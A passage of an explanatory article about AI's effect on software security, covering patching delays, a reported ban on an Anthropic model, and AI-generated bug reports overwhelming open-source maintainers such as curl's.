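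Joyce's alarm is a reason for Lyons's dull hygiene, which mostly means installing updates. An update can't protect customers from a zero-day until the maker has written it. After that, customers are at risk until they install it, and Joyce said in August that AI is shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw once it is public.

Lyons discussed Mythos and a related model, Fable 5, on The Register's podcast in June, a week after the Trump administration had in effect banned Fable 5. The episode notice, *Anthropic's Mythos mess just keeps getting more complicated*, predicts that an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, will soon make the same advances, but does not attribute the prediction to her. If the prediction is right, banning one company's model gives defenders only a little extra time, which they will need for patching.

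Much of that work falls to the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and AI has also increased the number of bug reports they have to review. Popular projects used to receive two or three a week, according to an estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and some now get hundreds at once. At two to eight hours per report, a batch of 100 would take one person 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work. Most of the reports may be worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of those he received in 2025 were legitimate, and he shut down the project's bug bounty.

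Newer models may make fewer false reports, which would save maintainers some reading, but every genuine flaw would still need a fix. At the RSA Conference where Lyons heard Joyce speak, security leaders Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos said AI was already finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be ‘insane’* (2026).
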